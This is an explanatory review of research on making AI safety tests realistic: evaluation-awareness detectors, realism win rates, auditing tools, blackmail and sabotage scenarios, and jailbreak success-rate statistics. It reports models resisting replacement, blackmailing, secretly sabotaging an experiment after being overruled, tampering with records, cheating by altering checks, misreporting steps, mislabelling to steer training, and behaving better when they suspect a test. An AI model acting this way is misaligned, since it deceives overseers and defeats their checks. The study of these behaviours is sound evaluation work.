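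Roughly 16,000 of about 300,000 real conversations (5.38%) were also wrongly labelled as tests. Many seemed to come from people informally testing what the model could do or asking for help with schoolwork. Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they used as the judge, also sometimes confidently rated real coding sessions as tests. Its scores clustered around a few values, so they were of little use for measuring small improvements.

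False alarms also affect what the target model could reasonably conclude. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a test, and a model flags every test but also 5.38% of real conversations. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would flag 100 tests and about 5,375 real ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged conversations would be tests. A model that had this information would have little reason to change its behaviour whenever a conversation looked like a test. But models may not have it, and a model that behaved badly only when it was almost certain nobody was testing it could still pass every test.

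### How realism win rate works

Judges may find it easier to compare two transcripts than to score one. To calculate a realism win rate, testers pair a test transcript with each of several real ones and count how often the judge picks the test as the real one. The rate should be about 50% if the judge can't tell the difference, and is 0% if it always recognises the test.

Kissane and colleagues built on a comparison by Souly and colleagues. They used two sets of real transcripts. The first had 25 coding sessions, all from the first author's use of Claude Code. The second had 30 transcripts: 10 coding sessions, 10 harmful requests from WildChat, and 10 WildChat conversations with users in unusual or vulnerable situations.

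The researchers checked the measure against the other two. When they gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, realism scores rose and stated awareness fell. The win rate varied more smoothly than the scores, which made it more useful for comparing small changes to a test.

This is fairly weak validation. Sonnet 4.5 was both the target model and the judge for all three measures, so the measures could agree because they share its mistakes. Agreement that one change improved realism also doesn't show that a rate of 32.8% corresponds to anything specific that a target model notices. Ahlqvist and colleagues, who used the measure later, say that their own win rates rely on unvalidated AI judgments.

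Kissane and colleagues also compared real transcripts with one another. Sonnet 4.5 consistently judged the harmful WildChat conversations less realistic than the others, though real people had written them. It judged the conversations with vulnerable users more realistic, and the coding sessions most realistic. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. A test of how a model handles a harmful request can therefore get a low win rate even if it perfectly imitates what users send.

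The rate also depends on how good the judge is. Ahlqvist and colleagues had each target model judge its own audits, which all came from the same auditor and scenarios. The win rate was 66% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.7. Haiku's audits can't have been that much more realistic than the others. Haiku is a smaller model and is probably worse at recognising audits. A win rate measured with an older judge may therefore be far too high for a newer model.

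### Separating the task from its surroundings

A low win rate doesn't show what made the test recognisable. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the task, such as a request to retrain the model's own replacement, from suspicion caused by the surroundings, such as a tool that returns an obviously fake result. To separate the two, they took real coding tasks from their own institute's use of Claude Code and had an auditor simulate the same tasks. When models compared the simulations with the real sessions, most did worse than chance at picking the test, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models still recognised the simulations of research sabotage, often because the stakes were unusually high.

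*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that awareness in open models depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was. But the surroundings matter again with newer models. Ahlqvist and colleagues had an auditor recreate 50 real Claude Code sessions from the user's first message. Even with the better of their two realism methods, the win rate stayed below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

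Suspicion caused by the task isn't always a flaw in the test. Souly and colleagues argue that if real users bring the same tasks, the model will be just as suspicious then, so its behaviour in the test will still be representative. Kissane and colleagues found a little direct evidence that real requests can make models suspicious. When Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 answered real harmful requests from WildChat, about 1% of the time they said that they might be in a test.

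### The order of the transcripts

Judges are more likely to call a transcript real if they read it second. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 compared ten simulated coding sessions with ten real WildChat conversations in both orders. Putting the simulated session second raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5. A team that always put the simulated session second could report much higher realism than a team that always put it first, even if both used the same transcripts.

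The obvious remedy is to use both orders equally often, but this doesn't remove the whole error. Suppose a judge picks the second transcript regardless of content in 40% of comparisons, and correctly recognises the test in the rest. The win rate is 0% when the test comes first and 40% when it comes second. The average is 20%, although the judge never had any reason to think that the test was real. More generally, if *b* is the share of comparisons decided by position and *w* is the win rate in the others, the balanced rate is

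*b*/2 + (1 − *b*)*w*

so position bias pulls every win rate towards 50%.

The same two judges also scored each transcript on its own, and every test's average score was lower than every real conversation's, which implied a win rate of 0% for the tests. When the judges compared transcripts in pairs, with the order balanced, Sonnet 4.5 still mistook the test for the real conversation in 28% to 45% of comparisons, and Opus 4.5 did so in 4.4% to 7%. If the formula above is roughly right, position bias alone would account for 15 to 21 percentage points of Sonnet's rate and at least half of Opus's.

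This was a small experiment with two judges from one company, and single scores also have errors. But a target model sees only its own conversation, with no second transcript for comparison, so a single score is closer to its situation. Testers who rely on the win rate should at least balance the order of the transcripts, report the rate for each position, and check that single scores support the same conclusion.

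### Looking real and being likely

None of these measures estimates how often a conversation will occur. A judge may rate Roger's log of specially chosen timestamps as realistic as a genuine log, even though an agent will almost certainly never see it in real use.

This can also happen with much less extreme scenarios. Suppose an auditor writes 1,000 versions of a workplace dispute, and the tester keeps the one that makes the model misbehave and has the highest win rate. If the transcript is completely convincing, the model probably did what it would do in a real dispute like that. But the win rate would be the same whether such a dispute arises every day or once in a decade.

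Real conversations can also look like tests, because people do send harmful requests, quiz chatbots and paste in their homework. A tester who removed everything that looked like a test from a set of real conversations would lose about one in 19 of them at the error rate of OpenAI's detector. With a judge like Sonnet 4.5, harmful requests would be among the first removed.

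## Making tests of AI agents realistic

A realistic test of a chatbot may need only one believable question, but a realistic test of an agent needs a believable working environment. For example, in a test of whether a coding agent will cheat when it can't fix a bug, the agent may read its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), list the folders, open a dozen files, check the history of changes and run the program several times. Everything it finds has to be consistent. If the agent deletes a file in its fourth step and finds it again in its twentieth, it has good evidence that it is being tested.

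Williams and colleagues point out that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one session, many of which depend on or change things outside the conversation. Testers can rarely recreate all of these things exactly, since they may include websites, databases and other people's work. They also can't safely run an unreleased model on live systems, where it might cause the kind of harm they are trying to predict, such as leaking data or breaking something. Many testers therefore have another AI model simulate the tools' results.

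### How Petri works

AI companies and outside testers increasingly use Anthropic's tool Petri for such tests. *Petri* (2025) describes how a researcher writes a brief for an AI auditor. In one example, the auditor poses as a hospital administrator and asks the target model to review a patient's case. The files include a memo revealing that administrators shut down AI systems that favour expensive treatments, and the target can disable the monitoring.

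The auditor uses this brief to invent everything the target sees, including the system prompt and the tools. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge then scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as how much the target deceived the user. The first release came with 111 briefs, which Anthropic tried on 14 models.

Early auditors asked leading questions and built obviously artificial scenarios. They also invented tools with names like "process_financial_data" without indicating how they might work. Anthropic told the auditor to prefer commonly used tools, such as web search and email, but the tools were still not fully realistic.

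Anthropic also found that the plot of a scenario can influence the result. In one set of tests, agents came across evidence of wrongdoing at a fictional organisation. Some tried to report the organisation even when all it had done was put sugar in sweets. Anthropic concluded that the models were responding partly to the structure of the story, apart from any ethical reasoning, so a test that resembles a whistleblowing story may itself prompt a model to report.

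### Correcting the auditor or giving it real material

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism filter, a separate model that reads each of the auditor's turns before the target sees it and sends back anything implausible. Anthropic also edited the briefs by hand, adding specific names and places, removing language that implied nobody was watching, and moving opportunities for misbehaviour to later in the conversation. On Claude models, the filter alone reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2%, the edited briefs alone by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%.

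A filter can't remove everything unusual, because the test depends on some of it. If a brief gives the target unusual authority to see whether the target abuses it, removing that authority makes it impossible to test for the abuse.

Rates of most kinds of misbehaviour stayed about the same, but several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. When Anthropic read the transcripts, it found that some models had missed or ignored the opportunity to misbehave, which now came later and among mundane material. The results therefore don't show whether the models that missed the opportunity would have resisted it.

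Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, with an index to help it choose, so that it had less to invent. In their main tests, the target had to fix a bug, but one of the checks on its work was impossible to pass honestly. The user had told the target not to change the checks, so changing them counted as cheating.

The library had raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, but it didn't significantly change Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for cheating, cheated slightly more in the realistic tests, though the error margins were wide.

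The judge's reasoning helps explain the higher win rate. With the library, the judge much less often cited a "too clean" transcript as a sign of a test. It noticed inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a real codebase is harder for the auditor to keep track of than a small invented one. The approach didn't carry over to ordinary chat, where giving the auditor examples of real users' messages made its own messages hardly more realistic.

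### Critique refinement and DISH

Ahlqvist and colleagues wanted a method that would keep improving realism as testers spent more computing power. Their critique refinement works on every turn the auditor takes:

1. The auditor drafts its next move, such as a user's message or a tool's result.
2. A copy of the target model reads the conversation and explains what would make the draft look more like real use.
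3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. Another copy of the target compares the two versions, and the one it finds more realistic goes forward.

The main version revises each of four drafts twice in this way, then compares the four winners in a knockout tournament. Each turn therefore takes 12 drafts, 8 critiques and 11 comparisons.

The same researchers developed DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness), which runs the target inside a real coding tool such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. The tool supplies the system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders that the agent would receive in real use. The auditor still writes the user's messages and the results of commands.

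The table shows realism win rates before and after each change. The DISH tests used only coding scenarios, so the two columns aren't comparable.

| Target model | Critique refinement | DISH |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

Only the DISH gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant, and DISH didn't reduce how often models mentioned being tested. In the coding scenarios, using both methods gave the highest win rate on every model, but the rate on GPT-5.5 was still only 9%.

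Some of the gain from critique refinement is hard to interpret because copies of the target model both chose the drafts and judged the finished transcripts. The method may have selected for what that model rates as realistic. That is useful if the aim is to keep the model from detecting the test, but it makes the gain weaker evidence that the conversations resemble real use.

Critique refinement also tends to move a test away from its purpose. The most realistic version of a sabotage test might contain nothing to sabotage. When GPT-5.5 was the target, a judge's score for how well the audits followed their briefs fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5's feedback caused the drop, since only about 9% of its critiques took the test's purpose into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's.

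Having the model under test help design the test also creates a security problem. The model could give its copies bad advice so that it can recognise its tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this, and expect that testers could detect it in current models.

### OpenAI's tool simulator

Williams and colleagues began with real work. They took about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had a newer model redo the last turn of each, with GPT-5.4 simulating the tools. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, saw the real ending beside the simulated one. Without help, the simulated ending passed for the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator four aids:

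- The original session, so that a repeated command could return the same result.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where the simulator could run commands.
- A searchable collection of real tool results from other sessions.
- Read-only access to network services.

With all four, the win rate rose to 49.5%, close to the ideal 50%.

The original session also records failures, such as a lost connection or an unavailable service. Williams and colleagues say that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned actions, so a simulator in which tools never fail could miss the most important situations to test.

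The 49.5% isn't comparable with the win rates for Petri, whose auditor has to invent the whole conversation. Replaying sessions also restricts testers to situations that have already come up, and the original session is less useful when the new model approaches the task differently. A developer who wants to know what an agent would do with powers nobody has given it yet still needs an invented scenario.

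### When the story gives the test away

Better files and tools can't make an implausible story plausible. Kissane and colleagues gave their library to an auditor running a shutdown scenario. The target, Claude Sonnet 4, worked through small coding jobs until it received an alert that a new model would replace it. The target could edit the script that would shut it down.

The win rate was close to 0% even with a library of real prompts, tools and code available. Rewriting the brief around a detailed machine-learning project raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the library to the new brief raised it only to 19.3%.

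Few real coding sessions include both an announcement that the agent will be replaced and a convenient way for the agent to prevent it. A tester can make the announcement less dramatic or hide it among routine work, but a test of whether the agent resists shutdown has to let it find out about the shutdown somehow.

### The blackmail experiments and their critics

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the best-known example of a contrived test, gave 16 models the role of Alex, an AI agent that handled a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut Alex down that afternoon and was having an affair. In the main version, Alex also had a goal of serving American interests, which conflicted with the company's new strategy.

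Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and Llama 4 Maverick in none. The researchers had deliberately closed off the alternatives so that misbehaviour would take one form that was easy to count. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive was out of reach, and that any successor would take the same view. The researchers also reported that models preferred ethical options when these were available.

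Critics objected that the coincidences were too neat, and that a model might treat the emails as a story in which blackmail was the obvious next step. They also asked when a model would encounter such text in real use. One critic rewrote the scenario as an ordinary switch to a competitor's model. Claude Opus 4 then blackmailed someone in only 1 of 30 runs, but it still tried to undermine the switch in about half. The results changed greatly again when the critic removed a sentence telling the model to consider what the situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals.

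The researchers conceded that the scenario was unrealistic, but said they were looking for proof that a model could do something this bad without being instructed to, despite its safety training. They saw the scenario as an early step in a search for the most realistic situation that still produces such behaviour.

This is a good defence of the experiment, since one example is enough to show that safety training can fail. But it doesn't make 96% an estimate of anything outside the experiment, or settle whether the models took the situation seriously. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* quotes transcripts in which Gemini called a version of the scenario "a classic puzzle setup" and concluded that blackmail was the solution. Google DeepMind had already removed the sentence about pursuing goals, which it considered an excessive nudge.

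### The summer 2026 scenarios

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for other failures in newer models. They tried many scenarios, kept those that produced striking behaviour, and ran three of the resulting agent scenarios 20 times on each of about a dozen models.

In one test, an agent at an AI lab had objected to an experiment, and its manager had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The ten other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, though most sometimes stopped or changed the experiment without permission and disclosed it.

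In another scenario, the founder of a failing company asked an agent to tidy up records that showed a suspicious payment. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. A third scenario gave agents a reason to leak evidence that a lab had misreported a safety result. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked it most often, in 3 of 20 runs.

Lynch and colleagues warn against using these numbers to rank models. They adjusted the scenarios while testing particular models, so a low rate for another model might mean only that they hadn't found the version that would produce the behavior. In 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but 20 runs are too few to tell whether suspecting a test affected its behavior.

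The researchers could draw a firmer conclusion from an experiment on AI judges. They showed a judge a transcript in which a model refused its operator's instructions, and asked whether the model had complied. As the judge, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 85.6% of the time when told that a "non-compliant" label would train future models not to refuse, and 16.7% of the time when told that a "compliant" label would do so.

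The transcripts covered unusual subjects, namely mass surveillance and experiments meant to distress AI models. But the judge saw the same transcripts in both conditions, so their strangeness can't by itself explain the difference. An artificial test can therefore be good evidence about what causes a behaviour even if it is weak evidence about how often the behaviour occurs.

### Temptation in ordinary work

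*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested agents on seven largely undramatic, office-like jobs, such as submitting a computing job before a deadline or keeping a cloud service within its budget. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team without approval. The agent had to discover the shortcut for itself, and a program later checked the files and accounts to see whether the agent had used it.

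The researchers ran ten models three times each on eight versions of each job, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

The rules allowed the shortcut in two of the eight versions. The reported differences between versions imply that about 18 of the 86 cases came from those two, so the 5.1% rate includes some cases that broke no rule.

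Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210, or by 15.7 percentage points. In one blocked job, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and said that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported that it was 500 credits short and left the job unfinished. Vague rules raised the rate by 4.8 points, but telling the agent that success was critical made no difference.

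The researchers reviewed the transcripts and confirmed 83 of the 86 cases of agents taking the shortcut. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official procedure first. A test that ends after a few steps, or in which the official procedure always works, would miss much of this behaviour.

The blackmail scenario also left the agent no honest way out, which is partly why it looked contrived. But normal procedures are often blocked in real work, such as when a manager is on holiday or a budget has run out. Testers can keep the blocked procedures and leave out the affair.

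The two studies used different models and measured different behaviour, so they can't show how much of the difference between 96% and 5.1% is due to realism. The office jobs were still simplified, with no real users or lasting consequences. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 transcripts in which a model clearly said it might be in a test, though models may also have suspected this without saying so.

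### Whether realism raises or lowers measured misbehaviour

If models behave well only because they recognise tests, more realistic tests should reveal more misbehaviour. The results differ from model to model.

| Target model | Change to the test | Measured misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Real prompts, tools and code | Slightly higher, with wide error margins |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Real prompts, tools and code | No significant change |
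| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Critique refinement | 23% → 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Critique refinement | 10% → 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Critique refinement | 14% → 16%, within noise |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Critique refinement | Higher |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Critique refinement | Higher |
| GPT-5.5 | Critique refinement | Lower |

The first two rows come from Kissane and colleagues, who measured cheating. The others come from Ahlqvist and colleagues, whose percentages are average scores for how concerning the behaviour was, not shares of runs. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite a study of Gemini agents by Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, in which sabotage fell almost to zero when the tests had more realistic surroundings and fewer nudges to misbehave. Having fewer nudges may have contributed as much to that drop as the realism did.

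Other evidence also indicates that some models misbehave less when they suspect a test. In the 2025 blackmail study, Anthropic asked Claude to decide whether it was in a test before it acted. Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real. Lynch and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes the same pattern for covert harmful behaviour.

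Google DeepMind studied Gemini's reasoning in three sets of tests, including the blackmail scenario. Gemini acted unethically less often than usual when its reasoning treated the situation as a possible trap or safety test, and more often when it treated the situation as a puzzle or a simulation in which it was playing a part. The researchers didn't show that these interpretations caused the behaviour. If the interpretations did cause it, an unrealistic test could make Gemini look either safer or more dangerous than it is, and testers wouldn't know which.

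Changes in awareness don't explain all the results in the table, because critique refinement also changes what happens in the test. For every target, the audits became longer, subtler and more gradual. GPT-5.5 no longer faced the crises that had led it to take drastic action. Opus 4.8 now had long tasks, and sometimes skipped a required approval or reported steps it hadn't taken. To measure the effect of realism alone, testers would have to keep the same temptation in both versions and change only the details that reveal that it's a test.

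### Better tests or more attempts

Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried using a similar amount of computing power for more attempts. They let the ordinary Petri auditor take 235 turns instead of 30 and rewind at any point to try something else. A typical audit produced eight separate attempts with Sonnet 4.6, nine with Opus 4.8 and five with GPT-5.5.

For all three models, the worst attempt showed more concerning behaviour than the single audit with critique refinement, but was much less realistic on average. Even the most realistic attempt was less realistic than that audit. With Sonnet 4.6 as the target, its win rate was 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement.

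Some of the extra misbehaviour comes from having more chances to see it. If a model misbehaves in 10% of independent attempts, the chance of seeing misbehaviour at least once in eight attempts is 57%. Petri's auditor can learn from each attempt, so the attempts aren't independent and the true chance may be higher.

Ahlqvist and colleagues recommend making more attempts for testers who want to find as much misbehaviour as possible, since current models rarely seem to behave well just because they suspect a test. They recommend critique refinement for testers who worry that a model is behaving well for that reason. In either case, a tester who reports the worst of eight attempts should also report the other seven.

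## Deciding whether a result counts as a finding

After a search turns up bad answers, testers have to decide which to report as findings. Jailbreak researchers usually work through a fixed list of harmful requests, count a success whenever an input gets a harmful answer to one of them, and rank attacks by their success rates. This standard works for testing whether any input can break the model. It works less well for comparing attacks or models, because testers can change the success rate a great deal without changing the attack or the model.

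### How testing choices change the attack success rate

Suppose a hypothetical model always complies with 10 requests on a list of 100, complies with each of 50 others 5% of the time, and always refuses the remaining 40. A tester who tries each request once should expect a success rate of 12.5%, while one who tries each request 50 times and counts a request as a success if any try works should expect 56%.

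Suppose the ten requests that always work are harmless questions about dating apps. Without them, the single-try rate falls to 2.8%. If the tester switches to a less accurate judge, which misses 10% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, the single-try rate rises back to 12%, mostly because of false alarms. With 50 tries, the rate passes 99%, since almost every request gets at least one false alarm.

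| Requests | Judge's error rate | One try | Best of 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0% | 12.5% | 56% |
| The 90 harmful ones | 0% | 2.8% | 51% |
| The 90 harmful ones | 10% | 12% | Over 99% |

Chouldechova and colleagues found all three problems in published work on older models. One study compared the optimised strings of 2023 with an attack that changes only the settings that control how a model picks its words. On a Llama 2 model, the success rate was 89% for the settings attack and 31% for the strings. But the settings attack used the best of 392 answers to each request, while the strings got only one answer per request. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

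They also sent 160 requests to another Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no attack and the randomness turned up, and got a success rate of 83%. In an earlier study that also allowed about 50 tries, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on that model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, a new jailbreak that can't clearly beat simple repetition hasn't achieved much.

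Some of those 160 requests weren't harmful. One asked how subscriptions on adult websites work. Only one of the ten requests in the political category clearly broke OpenAI's policy, although the earlier study had presented success rates above 80% in that category as a failure to enforce the policy.

The judge's mistakes can also make equally safe models look different. Let *r* be the true success rate, *t* the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate for a single try is

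*tr* + *f*(1 − *r*)

A judge can be equally accurate on two equally harmful models and still produce different measured rates. Suppose both models give harmful answers 50% of the time, and the judge labels 80% of each model's answers correctly. If it flags 90% of the first model's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%. If it flags 76% of the second model's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 46%. Changing the judge can even reverse a ranking. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, an attack's measured success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

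Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. They don't apply this to red-teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour.

### What a realism constraint adds

A tester who wants to claim that ordinary users will run into a failure must also show that the user did not ask for the harm, which is what the filter used by Rahn and colleagues checks, and that the answer breaks a rule. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that testing against clear product safety specifications should take priority over abstract social biases or ethical principles. Clear specifications make disputes easier to settle, but testers who rely on them may overlook harms that nobody wrote down. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who design and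 evaluate red-teaming datasets, and argue that testers' choices of prompts, categories and metrics partly determine what counts as harm.

To count as a finding, a failure should recur when the prompt is reworded, since users are unlikely to repeat the exact wording. A tester can write 20 new versions of the prompt before trying any of them, then report the results for all 20.

A result should also recur when the tester samples new answers. Suppose a tester runs 500 scenarios once each, and the model has a 1% chance of misbehaving in each one. The tester should expect about five alarming transcripts, even though nothing about those five scenarios is special. Running each of the five another 100 times would reveal this, as long as the tester leaves the original run out of the count.

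A result counts as a finding only if the situation tested could arise in real use. Chat logs, incident reports or accounts from people who do the job in question are better evidence of this than a judge's impression that the transcript looks real.

Testers have to report how many inputs they tried. One failure in 20 ordinary questions is alarming, but one in two million may be too rare to matter unless it is severe.

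A failure can meet these requirements without being frequent. OpenAI's public bounty programme for safety problems accepts an attack that hijacks a user's agent only if it works at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). That threshold is sensible for picking out reliable attacks, but it would exclude nearly all the rare failures that matter when millions of people use a model. The programme also excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI runs private campaigns for some of them, such as those involving biological risks.

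### Four invented results under both standards

| Result | Jailbreak standard | Realism standard | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a computed string added to the request, a model helps with malware in 9 of 10 answers | Counts | Doesn't count: the user asks for harm, and nobody types the string by accident | The model can give this help, and anyone who has the string can probably get it |
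| A man asks in plain words for help finding a former partner who is hiding from him, and the model helps in 6 of 20 answers | Counts if the request is on the list | Doesn't count as a failure with ordinary users, despite the natural wording | This kind of misuse takes no skill |
| Someone asks how far apart to take two common painkillers, and 3 of 1,000 answers recommend a dangerous dose | Usually missed, because the question isn't on the list | Counts if other wordings also produce dangerous answers | An innocent user can get dangerous advice |
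| An agent learns that it will be replaced, finds its manager's password within the hour, and locks the manager out in 12 of 20 runs | Counts if the action is on the list | Doesn't count until it recurs in a more plausible situation | Safety training doesn't prevent this action in every situation |

The man looking for his former partner could do serious harm, and a developer might reasonably fix that failure before any of the others. His case falls outside the realism standard only because the standard is limited to people who mean no harm.

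Even if someone added the painkiller question to a jailbreak list, a test that asked it once would miss the dangerous answer 99.7% of the time.

The agent's 60% is a rate for one scenario, useful mainly for comparison with a version in which nobody plans to replace the agent.

### The 2024 DEF CON challenge

In August 2024, the organizers of a red-teaming challenge at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, asked participants for more than single jailbreaks. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) write in *To Err is AI* that the 495 participants submitted 200 reports on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

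Each report had to demonstrate a flaw, meaning unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope. The organisers gave participants a model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs, and deliberately filled it with claims that OLMo couldn't meet. A panel judged whether each flaw was important, was supported by the evidence, and contradicted the card.

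One claim was that OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single toxic answer doesn't contradict that. If a model refuses exactly 95% of such questions, it will answer at least 2 out of 20 about 26% of the time, but at least 10 out of 100 only about 3% of the time. Participants therefore needed large samples to show that the claim was false.

Many participants submitted single prompts anyway. On the first day, the panel began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks, so by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying $50 for them. This frustrated one security engineer who had relied on jailbreaks, but the engineer went on to demonstrate more general failures and won two $500 prizes, plus $1,000 for the best body of work.

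CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an account by the winner of the prize for best single submission. The winner started with a jailbreak that obtained advice on bioterrorism, then switched to ordinary-sounding legal questions about laws that didn't exist. One prompt asked for a summary of an invented Nevada bill on "AI sanitation" for a case about food trucks, and OLMo wrote a summary that included a bill number. The winner had eight prompts that usually worked, but the panel asked for 20.

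Using invented laws made the answers easy to check, because any summary of such a law had to be false. It also made the questions somewhat artificial, since lawyers mostly ask about laws that exist. But the harm was realistic, because lawyers had already submitted court papers citing cases that chatbots had made up.

The challenge's rules affected what participants found. The Allen Institute responded to the winning report by changing the model card to rule out legal advice, but did not change OLMo's behaviour. If the card had said this from the start, the same answers might not have won. The panel also began requiring submissions in English because its members had trouble grading other languages. That rule would have excluded failures like those Rahn and colleagues later found with questions in Chinese and Russian.

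Some failures attributed to the model were partly failures of the surrounding system. When the safety filter detected a harmful request, it instructed OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the answer, and OLMo didn't always refuse. The panel discovered this only while processing the reports. The organisers did log every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide their failed attempts.

### How instructions change the results

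Testers can also influence the results through the instructions they write before the search begins. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises and adapted them to physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy. They wrote each version at three levels of detail, which for physical harm ranged from naming only that category to naming a particular poison.

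This produced 45 sets of instructions. The same attacker model wrote 100 prompts from each set, refined them, and sent them to five target models. After removing failed responses, the researchers had 20,812 results, all scored by one judge.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definition of the harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
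| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Level of detail about the risk | 18.3% broad, 16.1% intermediate, 17.3% specific |

The effect of more specific instructions depended on the type of harm. Moving from broad to specific instructions raised the success rate for psychological harm from 20.7% to 22.7%, but lowered it for autonomy from 19.2% to 15.3%. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five target models, the rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% to 5.3%. Testing with only the specific instructions could therefore make GLM-5.2 look much safer than testing with the broad ones.

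Feffer and colleagues estimate that changing the kind of harm typically multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and that changing the target model multiplied them by about 1.31. The first change would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20%, and the second would raise it to about 21%. If two teams test different models with different instructions, a gap of three or four percentage points between their results may therefore be weak evidence about the models.

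The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker than the evidence about detail, because the researchers varied the detail themselves, but the examples and definitions came with the original instructions. There were only five of these originals, so other differences between them could explain part of the effect. The main patterns did reappear when the researchers used a frontier model as the attacker and when they used it as the target.

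### Dismissing severe failures and generalising from selected ones

Testers who apply a realism standard too confidently may dismiss a failure because it would never happen to anyone they know. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work closely with it. They found that subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release. The interviewees were 26 years old on average and only two were women, so they may have struggled to guess what a lonely pensioner would ask a chatbot.

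A severe failure can also deserve attention even if it is unlikely, just as very rare attackers can justify a burdensome defence. Anyone who dismisses such a failure as unrealistic should be able to name the unrealistic detail, so that testers can change it and run the test again. In the invented agent scenario, they could put a week of routine work between the news of the replacement and the discovery of the password. If the agent still locks the manager out, the coincidence in timing didn't cause the failure.

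The opposite mistake is to present a selected example as typical. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Researchers had noted the most impressive signs without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

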